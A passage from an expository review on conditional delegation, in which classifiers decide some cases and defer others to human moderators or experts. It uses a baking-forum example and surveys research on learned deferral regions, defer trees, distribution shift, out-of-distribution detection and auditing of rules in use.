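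All eight models are now old, and each person saw only one answer before revising. Lai and colleagues' interface requires a smaller generalization, from some comments containing a word to others containing the same word. A moderator who has seen the classifier handle "idiot" well would still be unwise to add "moron" without checking it.

People may also respond to errors by using a model less overall, without working out where it fails. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people work with an AI that generated diagrams, and made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time on easier or harder diagrams. People used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easier diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on harder ones. The experiment measured people's willingness to use the AI, so we don't know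 whether they could have described where it fails.

Written descriptions can help people predict when a model will fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, gave 20 people descriptions of where an older language model did well or badly. Participants predicted whether the model would fail on the same 20 multiple-choice questions before and after reading the descriptions. Eighteen improved, although practice may explain some of this because there was no comparison group. Participants' accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit.

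A keyword rule avoids this difficulty because a computer can check whether a comment contains "idiot". The forum would face the difficulty again if its moderators wrote a broader region, such as "comments that give medical advice", because a person or a model would have to decide which comments belong in it.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) later gave people a similar choice. They ran two trivia tournaments in which nine teams of experienced players competed with AI teammates that could answer on their own. Before hearing a question or seeing the AI's answer, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Each game had a theme, so muting an AI was close to excluding it from a region. Teams muted AIs up to 30% more on subjects where the AIs struggled, such as music and spatial reasoning.

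The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with the AIs always active. The teams achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how each AI would answer. But only 9% of their muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost points.

The players could see during the game whether their AI had answered correctly, which forum moderators seldom can. In another part of the tournament, the players saw the AIs' answers and confidence scores before deciding. In the few cases where they followed the scores and revised their answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time. The two results come from different kinds of decision, but they fit the idea that people can judge an AI by subject even when its confidence scores are of little use.

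### Keeping the regions reliable

Lai and colleagues scored each participant's rules on the same comments the participant had searched, so the results don't show how well the rules would work on future comments. Participants also spent only about ten minutes writing at least ten rules. At roughly a minute per rule, they didn't have time to read the 100 or so comments needed for a reasonably precise audit of one region.

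A list of words can also become outdated when the forum updates its model. Stringham and colleagues compared several language models on 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one required. They counted a skill as a weak spot if the model got at least a third of the problems requiring it wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five weak spots and the newer GPT-4o had one. People who had learned GPT-3.5-turbo's weaknesses would have avoided using GPT-4o for some skills that were no longer weak spots. The opposite mistake is more dangerous for conditional delegation, because a forum could keep trusting a model in a region where the update had made it worse.

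Lai and colleagues leave open how people should revise their rules after a model update. One option is to keep a set of comments with independently checked labels for each word on the list. The labels don't depend on the model, so the forum could run each new version on the same comments and drop any word for which precision had fallen. The forum would then need labelled data, and one attraction of the method is that people can start without it. The check also wouldn't detect changes in how members use a word after the forum collected the comments.

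### Control and what it costs

A moderator can read the list and delete a word that causes trouble. Deleting "idiot" doesn't affect comments that contain only other listed words, whereas raising a probability threshold can change decisions on every topic.

Some work on AI agents, which carry out actions as well as make predictions, also calls for explicit rules. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, argue that when developers decide what an agent may do alone, they bury those decisions in its prompts and settings. They propose recording them in a policy that grants different levels of authority.

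Someone who can read a rule may still be unable to fix it. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience to build personal filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Participants had 15 minutes with each of three methods: labelling examples, writing keyword rules and describing unwanted comments to a version of GPT-4. Each person had already marked 100 comments to keep or remove, and the researchers used these to test the filters.

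Participants found keyword rules easiest when they wanted to block a specific topic or event. They could see which word had caused a mistake but often couldn't correct it, because whether the word was objectionable depended on the context. Conditional delegation could help, since the model also uses the rest of the comment. Keyword rules and descriptions did not differ significantly in precision, but recall was 23 percentage points lower with keyword rules (recall is the share of unwanted comments that a filter caught).

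Adding a model to the same keyword rules could not have raised recall, because conditional delegation never reports a comment that the keyword filter would miss. More time might have raised it, since recall with keyword rules was still rising when the 15 minutes ran out. Precision did not improve in the same way, because people mostly added new categories of unwanted comments and spent less effort refining existing ones.

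How much low recall matters depends on what happens to the comments that no rule covers. Lai and colleagues gave recall low priority because volunteer moderators have little time. A forum that wanted to protect its members from most abuse would need a list of far more than ten words, and it would still miss some abuse, such as "Crawl back under your rock", that contains no word likely to be on a list.

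People who write the rules can also bring their own biases into the system. A moderator may list insults common among newcomers but overlook the ones long-time members use. Lai and colleagues note that people could use their rules to keep a biased model away from cases it handles unfairly, but could also introduce unfairness of their own. In one Reddit comment in their data, a Pakistani user complained about being banned for using a short form of the word "Pakistani". The model wrongly labelled the comment toxic. A moderator who listed that word as a slur would have allowed the system to report the user for describing their own experience.

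The forum could keep a readable list and still use the probabilities. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents, with people approving rules for what an agent may do instead of approving every action. In the simpler version, the agent may take an action only if the action meets all the written conditions. In the other version, the system estimates the probability that the action meets them, and the required probability never falls as the action becomes more serious. On the baking forum, the system might require a probability of 0.6 to report a comment containing "idiot" to a moderator and 0.95 to delete it.

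## Regions found by an algorithm

When people can't find regions by reading examples, as the crowdworkers could with insults, an algorithm can search for them in records. A hospital, for example, may have records of how its model and its radiologists judged the same images. Learning to defer also searches such records, but nobody can understand the set of inputs it finds. The methods in this section look for regions that people can understand, or for a few groups that people can examine one by one.

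### Teaching people where to rely on a model

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies a workflow in which a person sees the model's answer and then decides every case. This is assistance, not deferral, but the person still has to choose each time whether to use the model's answer. The paper's algorithm, IntegrAI, finds regions where people make this choice badly, so that lessons can correct it. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe such regions themselves, and only half did so accurately.

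For each past case, the algorithm needs the correct answer, the answer a person gave without help, and whether people used the model's answer when they could see it. The model must not have trained on these cases, or it would look more accurate than it is. The value of a region is then

gain = errors people make there now − errors they would make by following one recommendation throughout the region.

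Suppose the baking forum's moderators see the classifier's answer next to each of 200 comments about old quarrels. On their own they are right 90% of the time, and the classifier is right 70% of the time. If they accept the classifier's answer on half of the comments, they make 30 errors on that half and 10 on the other, for a total of 40. Ignoring the classifier on all 200 would leave 20 errors, so the gain from teaching them to ignore it is 20 fewer errors. If they already ignored it, the gain would be zero and they would not need a lesson about this region, even though the classifier would be just as unreliable there.

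IntegrAI defines regions using an embedding, which turns each image or text into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. Each region has a center, a radius and a weight for each number in the list, and it contains the cases whose weighted distance from the center is less than the radius. The list also includes the model's advice, so a region can depend on the model's output as well as its input.

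The search faces a technical obstacle. A tiny change in the radius usually moves no case in or out, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Mozannar and colleagues therefore give each case *i* a degree of membership *m*ᵢ, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the case moves into the region. They maximize

Σ *m*ᵢ*g*ᵢ − λ × (penalties for a region that is too large, too small or too mixed),

where *g*ᵢ is 1 if the recommendation prevents an error on case *i*, −1 if it causes one, and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets how much the penalties count. A region is too mixed if the better choice varies too much from case to case. In one set of tests, the limits were 1% and 20% of the data for size, and 80% of the cases had to share the same better choice.

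The algorithm solves this problem once for "use the model" and once for "ignore the model". It keeps the region with the higher gain if that gain exceeds a minimum, then recalculates the gains and looks for another region. Where regions overlap, the majority recommendation applies. Outside all the regions, people do what they did before.

A moderator cannot interpret a ball in an embedding space, so a language model describes the region in words. The model receives captions of 15 random cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a description that separates them. The algorithm then finds the outside case that best matches the description and the inside case that matches it worst, adds both to the examples, and asks for a new description. For one set of road photographs, the first description mentioned a highway at night but not that the road was empty, because the captions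 mentioned cars only when they were present. After the algorithm added a busy city street as a counterexample, the descriptions changed, and the third described a clear, uncongested highway at night.

Each lesson starts with one case from the region. The person sees the model's advice, answers the case, and learns whether they and the model were right. They then see the description, the recommendation, both accuracy figures for the region and a gallery of other cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong. They learn the region from its description, which may not match the ball exactly.

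Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. The regions came from the answers of 25 people, and new groups of 50 then judged 20 photographs in each condition. In the other, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions after seeing an answer and a one-sentence explanation from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw the region's recommendation while they worked.

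| Who decides | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with the model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, after lessons and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| The same, with recommendations but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic-light task, only the participants who had lessons without recommendations were significantly more accurate than those who had only the model (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). They were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. They used the model's answer on 25.5% of the photographs, compared with 16.5% without lessons. Adding recommendations raised this to 66.5% but did not raise accuracy, so using the model more often can't fully explain the improvement.

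It isn't clear how much the regions themselves contributed. Another group took shorter lessons, without descriptions, on regions found by an older method, and reached 80.4%. The difference of 2.2 points is within the margin of error, and the groups differed in both regions and lessons.

On the exam questions, the lessons had no effect. Recommendations without lessons seemed to do harm, although the drop to 69.8% was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.10). Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the lessons had no effect: the model was much better than the participants to begin with, and its explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already tell when to doubt it.

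The regions may also only loosely match where the model's accuracy changes. The researchers simulated models and people with known strengths, such as a model that was good in daylight and bad on highways, and checked whether the algorithm recovered the regions they had built in. On the adjusted Rand index, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 a perfect match, IntegrAI scored 0.02, 0.07 and 0.17 on three datasets. These scores are all low, though IntegrAI beat the older methods on two of the datasets.

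Every participant, with or without lessons, also saw a card listing the model's accuracy on several kinds of image, including 62% for photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% for photographs with none. These figures are little help to someone still trying to work out whether there is a traffic light. A region helps people decide when to trust a model only if they can recognize it before they know the answer.

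### Trees with "defer" leaves

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about a case, arranged so that each path of answers ends in a leaf. Normally every leaf assigns a label. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) and *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) allow some leaves to defer instead. Each leaf is a region with an exact description, such as "comments in diet threads that contain a link", so no language model has to describe it afterwards.

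In both papers, the fallback that receives the deferred cases is another model, which is more accurate than the tree but too complicated to read. The aim is to keep as many decisions as possible readable. The tree minimizes

errors + η × (number of deferred cases) + τ × (number of splits).

The errors include the tree's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the fallback's mistakes on the rest. The charge η is added for each deferred case, here because nobody can follow the resulting decision. On the forum, it would be 0.03 for the moderator's time. A split is one question in the tree, and the charge τ prevents splits that barely reduce the total from errors and deferrals. Schwartz and colleagues charge for leaves instead of splits, which favors the same trees because a binary tree has one more leaf than it has splits.

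To use this objective, the forum would assign the comments in each leaf to either the classifier or the moderators. For example, with 200 comments from the recipe threads and 200 from the diet threads, the classifier is right on 98% of the recipe comments and 82% of the diet comments, and the moderators are right on 90% of each.

| Possible leaf | Cost if the classifier decides | Cost if moderators decide | Lower cost |
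|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 comments | 40 | 40 + 12 = 52 | 40 |
| 200 recipe comments | 4 | 20 + 6 = 26 | 4 |
| 200 diet comments | 36 | 20 + 6 = 26 | 26 |

Without a split, the lowest possible loss is 40. Splitting by thread type gives a loss of 4 + 26 = 30, plus τ, so the tree should split if τ is less than 10. Once the splits are fixed, the algorithm can choose the option with the lower loss for each leaf independently.

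This changes if the forum limits the number of deferrals instead of setting a penalty for each one. Suppose moderators can read 1,500 comments, and the tree has three leaves that they would handle better. The leaves contain 1,000, 900 and 600 comments, and deferring them would prevent 100, 85 and 50 errors. Any single penalty per deferral selects the largest leaf first, because deferring it prevents the most errors per comment, and neither of the others then fits. Deferring the two smaller leaves instead exactly meets the limit and prevents 135 errors. Schwartz and colleagues treat the choice as a knapsack problem, the standard problem of packing the most valuable items into a limited space. They also construct datasets on which using a penalty instead of a limit does much worse, but in their experiments the two approaches differed by less than 0.3 points.

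#### Growing the tree

Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways to build the tree. The first searches exhaustively for the best tree, which takes too much memory on large datasets. The second chooses each split using the fallback's accuracy. The third and simplest grows an ordinary tree without regard to the fallback, then changes some of its leaves to "defer". Averaged over 15 datasets, the three methods scored between 84.8 and 85.4 for accuracy across all levels of coverage, so the simplest did almost as well as the others.

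They explain this with a bound. Let *R* be the error rate of the ordinary tree when it never defers, and *R*\* the lowest error rate of any such tree. If the leaves to defer are well chosen, the simple method's error rate exceeds the best achievable one at the same deferral rate by at most

*R*(1 − 2*R*\*) + α,

where α measures how unevenly the fallback's errors are spread over the possible regions. When α is zero and the ordinary tree is the best of its kind, the bound is never more than 1/8, which it reaches at an error rate of 1/4.

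With a person as the fallback, α could easily be larger. Suppose half the comments are quarrels and half are health claims, and the moderators are again right about 99% and 75% of them. Their average error rate is 13%, but it is 25% on health claims, so α is at least 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.13) = 0.06. If quarrels and health claims break the rules equally often, an ordinary tree might never separate them, because the topic alone wouldn't help it predict violations. A tree that also accounted for the moderators' accuracy would be more likely to separate them. On an artificial dataset that Schwartz and colleagues built with a fallback whose accuracy varied, the two methods that accounted for the fallback while growing the tree did better than the simple one.

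A forum would also need its moderators' answers, and independent labels, for enough comments to fill every leaf.

Trees can also help when concepts have too many combinations to list, as in the bird dataset of Pugnana and colleagues. Schwartz and colleagues built a tree on 112 bird concepts and limited it to eight questions per image. The tree matched the accuracy of a standard concept-based network while deciding 57% of the images itself. A person can follow any of those decisions by checking at most eight concepts, although the full tree can have up to 256 leaves.

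#### Errors among the deferred cases

Heile and colleagues use several trees in sequence. Each tree passes its deferred cases to the next, and only cases that every tree defers reach the fallback. By deferring about 40% of cases, the method came within two percentage points of the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used model made of many trees, on all 25 of their datasets.

They warn that a system like this can perform badly on the cases it defers. For a single tree with a fallback model, they measured the error rate separately for cases the tree kept and cases it deferred.

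| What the system predicts | Error on kept cases | Error on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|
| The label in a benchmark dataset called Pol | 0.07% | 6.56% |
| Whether a website is a phishing site | 0.68% | 11.84% |
| Whether demand for rental bikes is above the median | 1.57% | 14.88% |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 31.59% | 36.24% |

Some difference is expected because the tree defers the harder cases. But Heile and colleagues say the fallback may also have overfit. It would then look unusually accurate by chance in some parts of the training data, and the tree would defer there because no simple tree could match that accuracy. The fallback would be less accurate on new cases. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

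To reduce overfitting, they retrain the fallback at every stage, giving full weight to the deferred cases and less to the others, depending on their distance from the deferred region. This made the fallback smaller but not measurably more accurate on the deferred cases. A forum can't retrain its moderators this way. Moderators haven't memorized the training comments, so they can't overfit as a model does, but a tree could still send them a type of comment because they happened to do well on the few examples in the records.

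### Cases that no available model can separate

Alur and colleagues look for groups of cases on which a doctor could add something that no available model can. Let *F* be the set of models that a hospital could use. They call a set of inputs *S* indistinguishable if, for every model *f* in *F*,

| Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*) | ≤ α within *S*,

where α is now a small tolerance. The covariance, Cov, shows whether the cases with higher predictions are also the ones that more often have the disease. If it is close to zero for every model, the models may still be right that the group as a whole is at high risk, but they can't help to pick out the sick patients within it. If a doctor's answers do vary with the truth inside the group, the doctor is using something the models miss. Dividing all inputs into such groups is a form of multicalibration.

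They applied this to eight models for reading chest X-rays, from the leaderboard of a public competition. The test set had 500 images, each labelled by eight radiologists. The researchers took the majority view of five radiologists as the correct answer and compared the other three with the models. For atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, the radiologists and the models did about equally well overall.

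On 148 of the images, all eight models predicted a collapsed lung. In this group, one radiologist cleared 42.9% of the patients without a collapsed lung and caught 84.0% of those with one. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not.

| Who decides | Sick patients found, of 106 | Healthy patients cleared, of 42 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
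| Any of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 41 |

A system that relied on agreement between models, as *Crossmod* does, would have automated all 148 cases, because eight votes out of eight is the highest possible score. The radiologists could see differences between these patients that the unanimous vote did not reflect.

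The hospital may still not want to defer the 148 cases. If all errors are equally bad, handing them to the first radiologist prevents only one error, which hardly justifies reading 148 images. The second radiologist makes nine more errors than the models. If missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm, all three radiologists do worse than the models, because each misses some patients whom the models found.

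The radiologist's answer is more useful for adjusting the probability. Before anyone reads the images, each patient in the group has a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. If the first radiologist sees a collapse, the chance rises to 79%, and if not, it falls to 49%. A hospital could use this to decide who should have another test first. Alur and colleagues prove more generally that, within an indistinguishable group, predicting the outcome from the expert's answer gives a lower average squared error than any model in *F*. The reduction is at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's answer and the truth, minus 2α. But this method combines the expert's answer with the algorithm's prediction instead of deferring to one of them, and a radiologist still has to read every image in the group.

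The distinction between output rules and region rules is also less clear for the X-ray groups, because the researchers found them by clustering the images by the eight models' answers, without using the pixels. A rule that deferred the group of 148 would therefore be an output rule, but the opposite of the usual one, since it would defer when every model agrees.

A second experiment used a much larger class of models. Participants looked at photographs of teams that had tried to solve an escape room and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The best group of participants was right 67.3% of the time, while an algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it, was right 72.2% of the time. The researchers grouped the photographs by ranges of this algorithm's score, which they had trained aiming for a score that no small decision tree could improve on within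 any range. The participants' guesses still carried information in every range that contained photographs. The groups are again defined by an output, but the score already takes account of every region that a small tree could describe.

The X-ray results depend on how the images were grouped, and a different grouping might show a larger or smaller difference. Alur and colleagues also note that the usual confidence intervals for the models aren't strictly valid within the groups, because the models' predictions determined which images went into each group. They found a similar pattern for two of four other conditions and had too little data to tell for the remaining two.

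### Regions that look good by chance

All of these methods search records for regions, and they share the risk that some of the many candidates will look good by luck. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) faced this risk in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, which used data on 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, and a doctor decides whether to admit the patient. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% later needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or returned after being sent home. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the doctors.

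The doctors might still have known something that the score left out. To check, the researchers set aside a fifth of the patients and sorted the other 2,893 into groups that matched on all nine facts. No model that uses only those facts can tell patients in the same group apart, so if the doctors could, they must have used other information. But there were 669 groups, and most contained only a handful of patients. Testing each group would create what the researchers call a "severe multiple testing problem", because tests at the usual 5% level would flag about 33 groups even if the doctors knew nothing extra.

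One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Suppose the forum wants to know whether its moderators beat the classifier in a region, and looks only at comments on which they disagreed. If the two are equally good, each is right half the time on these comments. For a single test, it would be enough for the moderators to be right in six out of six disagreements. With 669 regions, they would need to be right in 15 out of 15 in each region tested, and many regions wouldn't contain 15 disagreements.

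Another remedy is to test fewer groups. The nine facts and the risk score allow more than 5,000 combinations, but the researchers reduced them to seven groups by requiring only that no tree with up to three levels of questions could separate the patients within a group. With seven tests, nine disagreements out of nine would be enough. This weakens the conclusion, because a more complicated model might still detect what the doctors saw.

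The correction is hard to apply to IntegrAI or to defer trees because neither searches a fixed list of regions. IntegrAI can center a region anywhere and give it any radius, and a defer tree chooses each split from many features and cutoffs. Minimum region sizes and penalties for splits make regions found by chance less common, but they don't show which of the regions found are real.

As with an audit of many regions, fresh data exposes most of the regions that did well by luck, however the search was done. The forum needs to sample only the regions it intends to use. If a search through 1,000 candidate regions finds five with perfect records, testing each on 50 new comments requires only 250 labels.

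The test has to cover each region separately. Mozannar and colleagues tried their lessons on new participants, which fairly tested the ten traffic-light regions as a set but couldn't show whether any particular one was real. That matters less when a person still makes every decision. But if the forum lets the classifier act alone in ten regions, and three of them looked good only by chance, good results in the other seven can hide the errors in those three. If the forum redraws a region after seeing how it did on the new comments, it has used those comments in the search and needs another sample to test the new version.

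## What happens to each rule when the inputs change

An audit measures a rule only on past comments. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a rule and the data it receives once it is running. The forum's mix of comments can change, for instance when comments about a fad diet fill the diet threads. The right answer for a kind of comment can change, as when a harmless word becomes an insult. The forum can also receive comments unlike any in its records, such as its first ones in Portuguese.

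### A new mix of familiar comments

In the earlier example, the classifier had a confidence of 0.90 on every comment but was right 98% of the time in recipe threads (group A) and 82% in diet threads (group B), or 90% overall. If group B grows from half of the comments to 80%, accuracy at a score of 0.90 becomes

0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 82% = 85.2%.

Accuracy within each group is the same as before, but the score is now too high on average. A threshold of 0.90 still leaves all 1,000 comments to the classifier, which makes 148 errors instead of 100. The region rule sends only the diet threads to moderators, who are right 90% of the time. It results in 84 errors, 4 by the classifier and 80 by the moderators. Its accuracy figures for the two groups still hold, but the moderators now have to read 800 comments instead of 500.

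Other changes in the mix of comments hurt the region rule instead. In the kitchen equipment threads, the classifier's accurate scores were 0.98 for half the comments and 0.62 for the other half, while the moderators were right about 80% of the time. If the comments scored 0.62 grow to 80% of the total, the classifier's accuracy over the region falls from 80% to 69.2%. Leaving the whole region to the classifier then results in 308 errors per 1,000 comments. A threshold between the two scores sends the lower-scoring comments to the moderators and results in 164 errors, 4 from the classifier and 160 from the moderators.

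So a rule can still work when the mix of the groups it separates changes, but not when the mix changes inside a group it treats as uniform. The forum can detect the first kind of change without labelling any comments, by counting the comments in each group and recalculating the average, as in the sum above.

### A new meaning for familiar comments

Suppose people in the recipe threads start calling each other "margarine" as an insult. The classifier still treats the word as an ingredient, and its accuracy in those threads falls from 98% to 85%. On 500 comments it now makes 75 errors instead of 10, while moderators who know the new meaning would make 50.

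The region rule still leaves the recipe threads to the classifier. A threshold does the same, even if the forum had used multicalibration to correct the score to 0.98, because that correction was based on comments written before the insult existed. Combining scores and regions doesn't help either, because the forum needs new labels to find out that the old accuracy figure is wrong.

The moderators' accuracy can change as well. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) note that most work on learning to defer assumes experts' accuracy is fixed, although people get tired. Their deferral rule also uses a recent record of whether the expert was right. It adapted better than earlier methods in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. The rule needs prompt feedback, which a forum would rarely have. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI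 agents in companies, proposes the more modest step of measuring how often human review succeeds, or stating the figure as an assumption.

### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

The examples above kept the scores fixed. A real classifier's confidence usually changes with its inputs, and if confidence fell as much as accuracy, a threshold would send the new mistakes to a person.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each network using clean images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The last column below shows the largest possible rise in accuracy from deferring 10% of the images, which assumes that the system would have misclassified every deferred image.

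| Test images | Average accuracy | Largest possible gain from deferring 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | 7.3 points |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 5.2 points |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points |

Almost all the models became overconfident. As the damage got worse, the gain from deferring the least confident 10% shrank towards zero, and for a few models it turned negative. Part of this drop comes from low accuracy alone, since a model that is wrong 85% of the time can't gain much from deferring a tenth of its cases. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve, compared with a perfect ordering of the same predictions, is better evidence that the ordering got worse. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud level 3, though it also depends partly on accuracy.

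Even after recalibration by temperature scaling on clean images, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average calibration error of 0.40 under level 3 cloud. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Choosing the network with the best calibration on clean images helped little, because the networks' ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking at cloud level 3.

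The damage was artificial, and at level 5 the cloud covered the whole picture, so a person might have done no better. But *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* also found that confidence ranked cases less well under a natural shift, when a cancer-detection model processed tissue images from a different hospital.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners, countries or patient populations. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Averaging several models also helped. For a single model, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data helped most.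 But better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar images, so a forum that expected little change might not want it. Lehmann and colleagues trained only the final layer of their pretrained networks, and it isn't known whether fine-tuning would have made them less overconfident.

#### Thirty months of malware

Malware detection is a harder test because apps change constantly and some people change them on purpose. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) evaluates ten Android malware classifiers over 30 months of real apps. Each classifier received 400 new labels a month. A separate simulation of deferral reset the threshold every month, using scores from the previous six months, to send about 400 apps to an analyst. This resembles a forum that sets its threshold by how much its moderators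 can read.

All the classifiers got worse over time, even with monthly updates. The classifier with the best F1 score never had the most reliable confidence ranking. For most classifiers, deferring the least confident cases lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps.

F1 can fall even when deferral improves accuracy on the remaining apps, because F1 doesn't count harmless apps that were correctly cleared. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 apps, catches 80 of 100 malicious ones and raises 20 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.80 and an accuracy of 96%. If it defers 40 correct detections and 10 errors, F1 falls to 0.73 while accuracy on the remaining apps rises to 96.8%. The result therefore shows that many classifiers were unsure about the malware they had correctly caught. An analyst would spend time confirming those detections, while confident mistakes went unreviewed.

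### Deferring inputs far from the training data

A comment in Portuguese may get an unjustifiably high confidence score. One response is to defer any input that is too unlike the training data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call this novelty rejection in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They contrast it with ambiguity rejection, which covers the cases Chow had in mind, where the training data includes similar inputs but the model can't reliably tell the labels apart.

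A common version uses the embedding of each input, *e*(*x*). Each class *c* has an average embedding μ_*c*, and the matrix Σ describes how embeddings vary within the classes. The model may decide only inputs in the region

*R* = {*x* : (*e*(*x*) − μ_*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_*c*) ≤ *t* for at least one class *c*}.

The expression on the left is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary little. Every input further away than the limit goes to a person, whatever the model's confidence, so this is a region rule, although not one that people can read.

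Hendrickx and colleagues note that a filter using only the input can go in front of any classifier but can't learn from the classifier's mistakes.

A keyword list gives some of the same protection without measuring distance. Most comments in Portuguese contain no listed English word, so in the general scheme of conditional delegation they go to manual review. A confidence threshold does not send unfamiliar comments to review by default. The keyword list stops protecting against a new kind of comment when the comment contains a listed word.

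#### When distance fails

A new kind of input can still be close to the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs as new. The AUROC was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC here is the chance that a random new picture is further away than a random familiar one. The network had learned to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, which did not require learning to tell cats from dogs.

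Choosing better features isn't a general solution, because the best ones depend on the new inputs, which the designer doesn't know in advance. In larger networks, keeping only the features that were best for detecting a particular set of new images raised the score by more than 10 points on average, but those features lowered the score on other sets.

Confidence has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues describe a cat-and-dog classifier that is confident about a picture of an airplane because the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. *CORE* (2026) notes that scores based on a model's outputs miss any new input that produces a confident answer. According to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), distance works well on inputs very unlike the training data and less well on those close to it. On the forum, distance would probably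 catch Portuguese but miss the insult "margarine", which is a familiar word in familiar threads.

Distance is also a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared scores for detecting errors made by a network that sorted small images into ten classes. The network's top probability had an AUROC of 0.92, and distance had 0.82. Combining distance with confidence scores gave 0.88, which was worse than the top probability alone.

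Gogulapati also used 1,000 labelled images to choose thresholds with a statistical guarantee that the error rate on accepted images would be at most 5%. A rule based on entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, accepted 84.8% of the test images, while the combined score accepted 80.6%. The test used one network, one dataset, a simple form of distance and no shifted images, so the results don't rule out using distance as a separate filter for new inputs. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population as the labelled ones, and a shift breaks that assumption.

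In the malware data, errors were concentrated among apps that were close to the training data by one distance-based score that Herzog and colleagues tested. A filter that used this score to defer the most distant apps would have missed those errors.

### Auditing a rule in use

Since neither confidence nor distance reliably reveals a change within a region, the forum has to keep checking decisions, including those the classifier made alone. Moderators already label plenty of comments, but only the ones the rule deferred, and those labels are little help in judging the rest. Herzog and colleagues likewise avoided using their monthly labels to estimate performance on accepted apps, because the system had picked the labeled apps for being uncertain.

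Suppose the forum checks 50 recipe comments every month and investigates if the classifier got five or more wrong. If accuracy is still 98%, the forum will investigate needlessly in about 0.3% of months. If accuracy drops to 85%, as it did with "margarine", each monthly check has about an 89% chance of prompting an investigation. If accuracy drops only to 95%, that chance is about 10%, but missing the drop wouldn't lead to the wrong choice of who decides, because the classifier would still be more accurate than the moderators, who are right 90% of the time.

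With many regions, the forum also has to divide its checks between them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to spend a fixed budget of human labels when an AI system's reliability differs between tasks and nobody knows by how much. For each task *q*, they estimate an average, such as the mean answer to a survey question, by combining cheap AI predictions with human answers. The goal is to minimize

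Σ *w*_*q* *A*_*q* / *n*_*q*,

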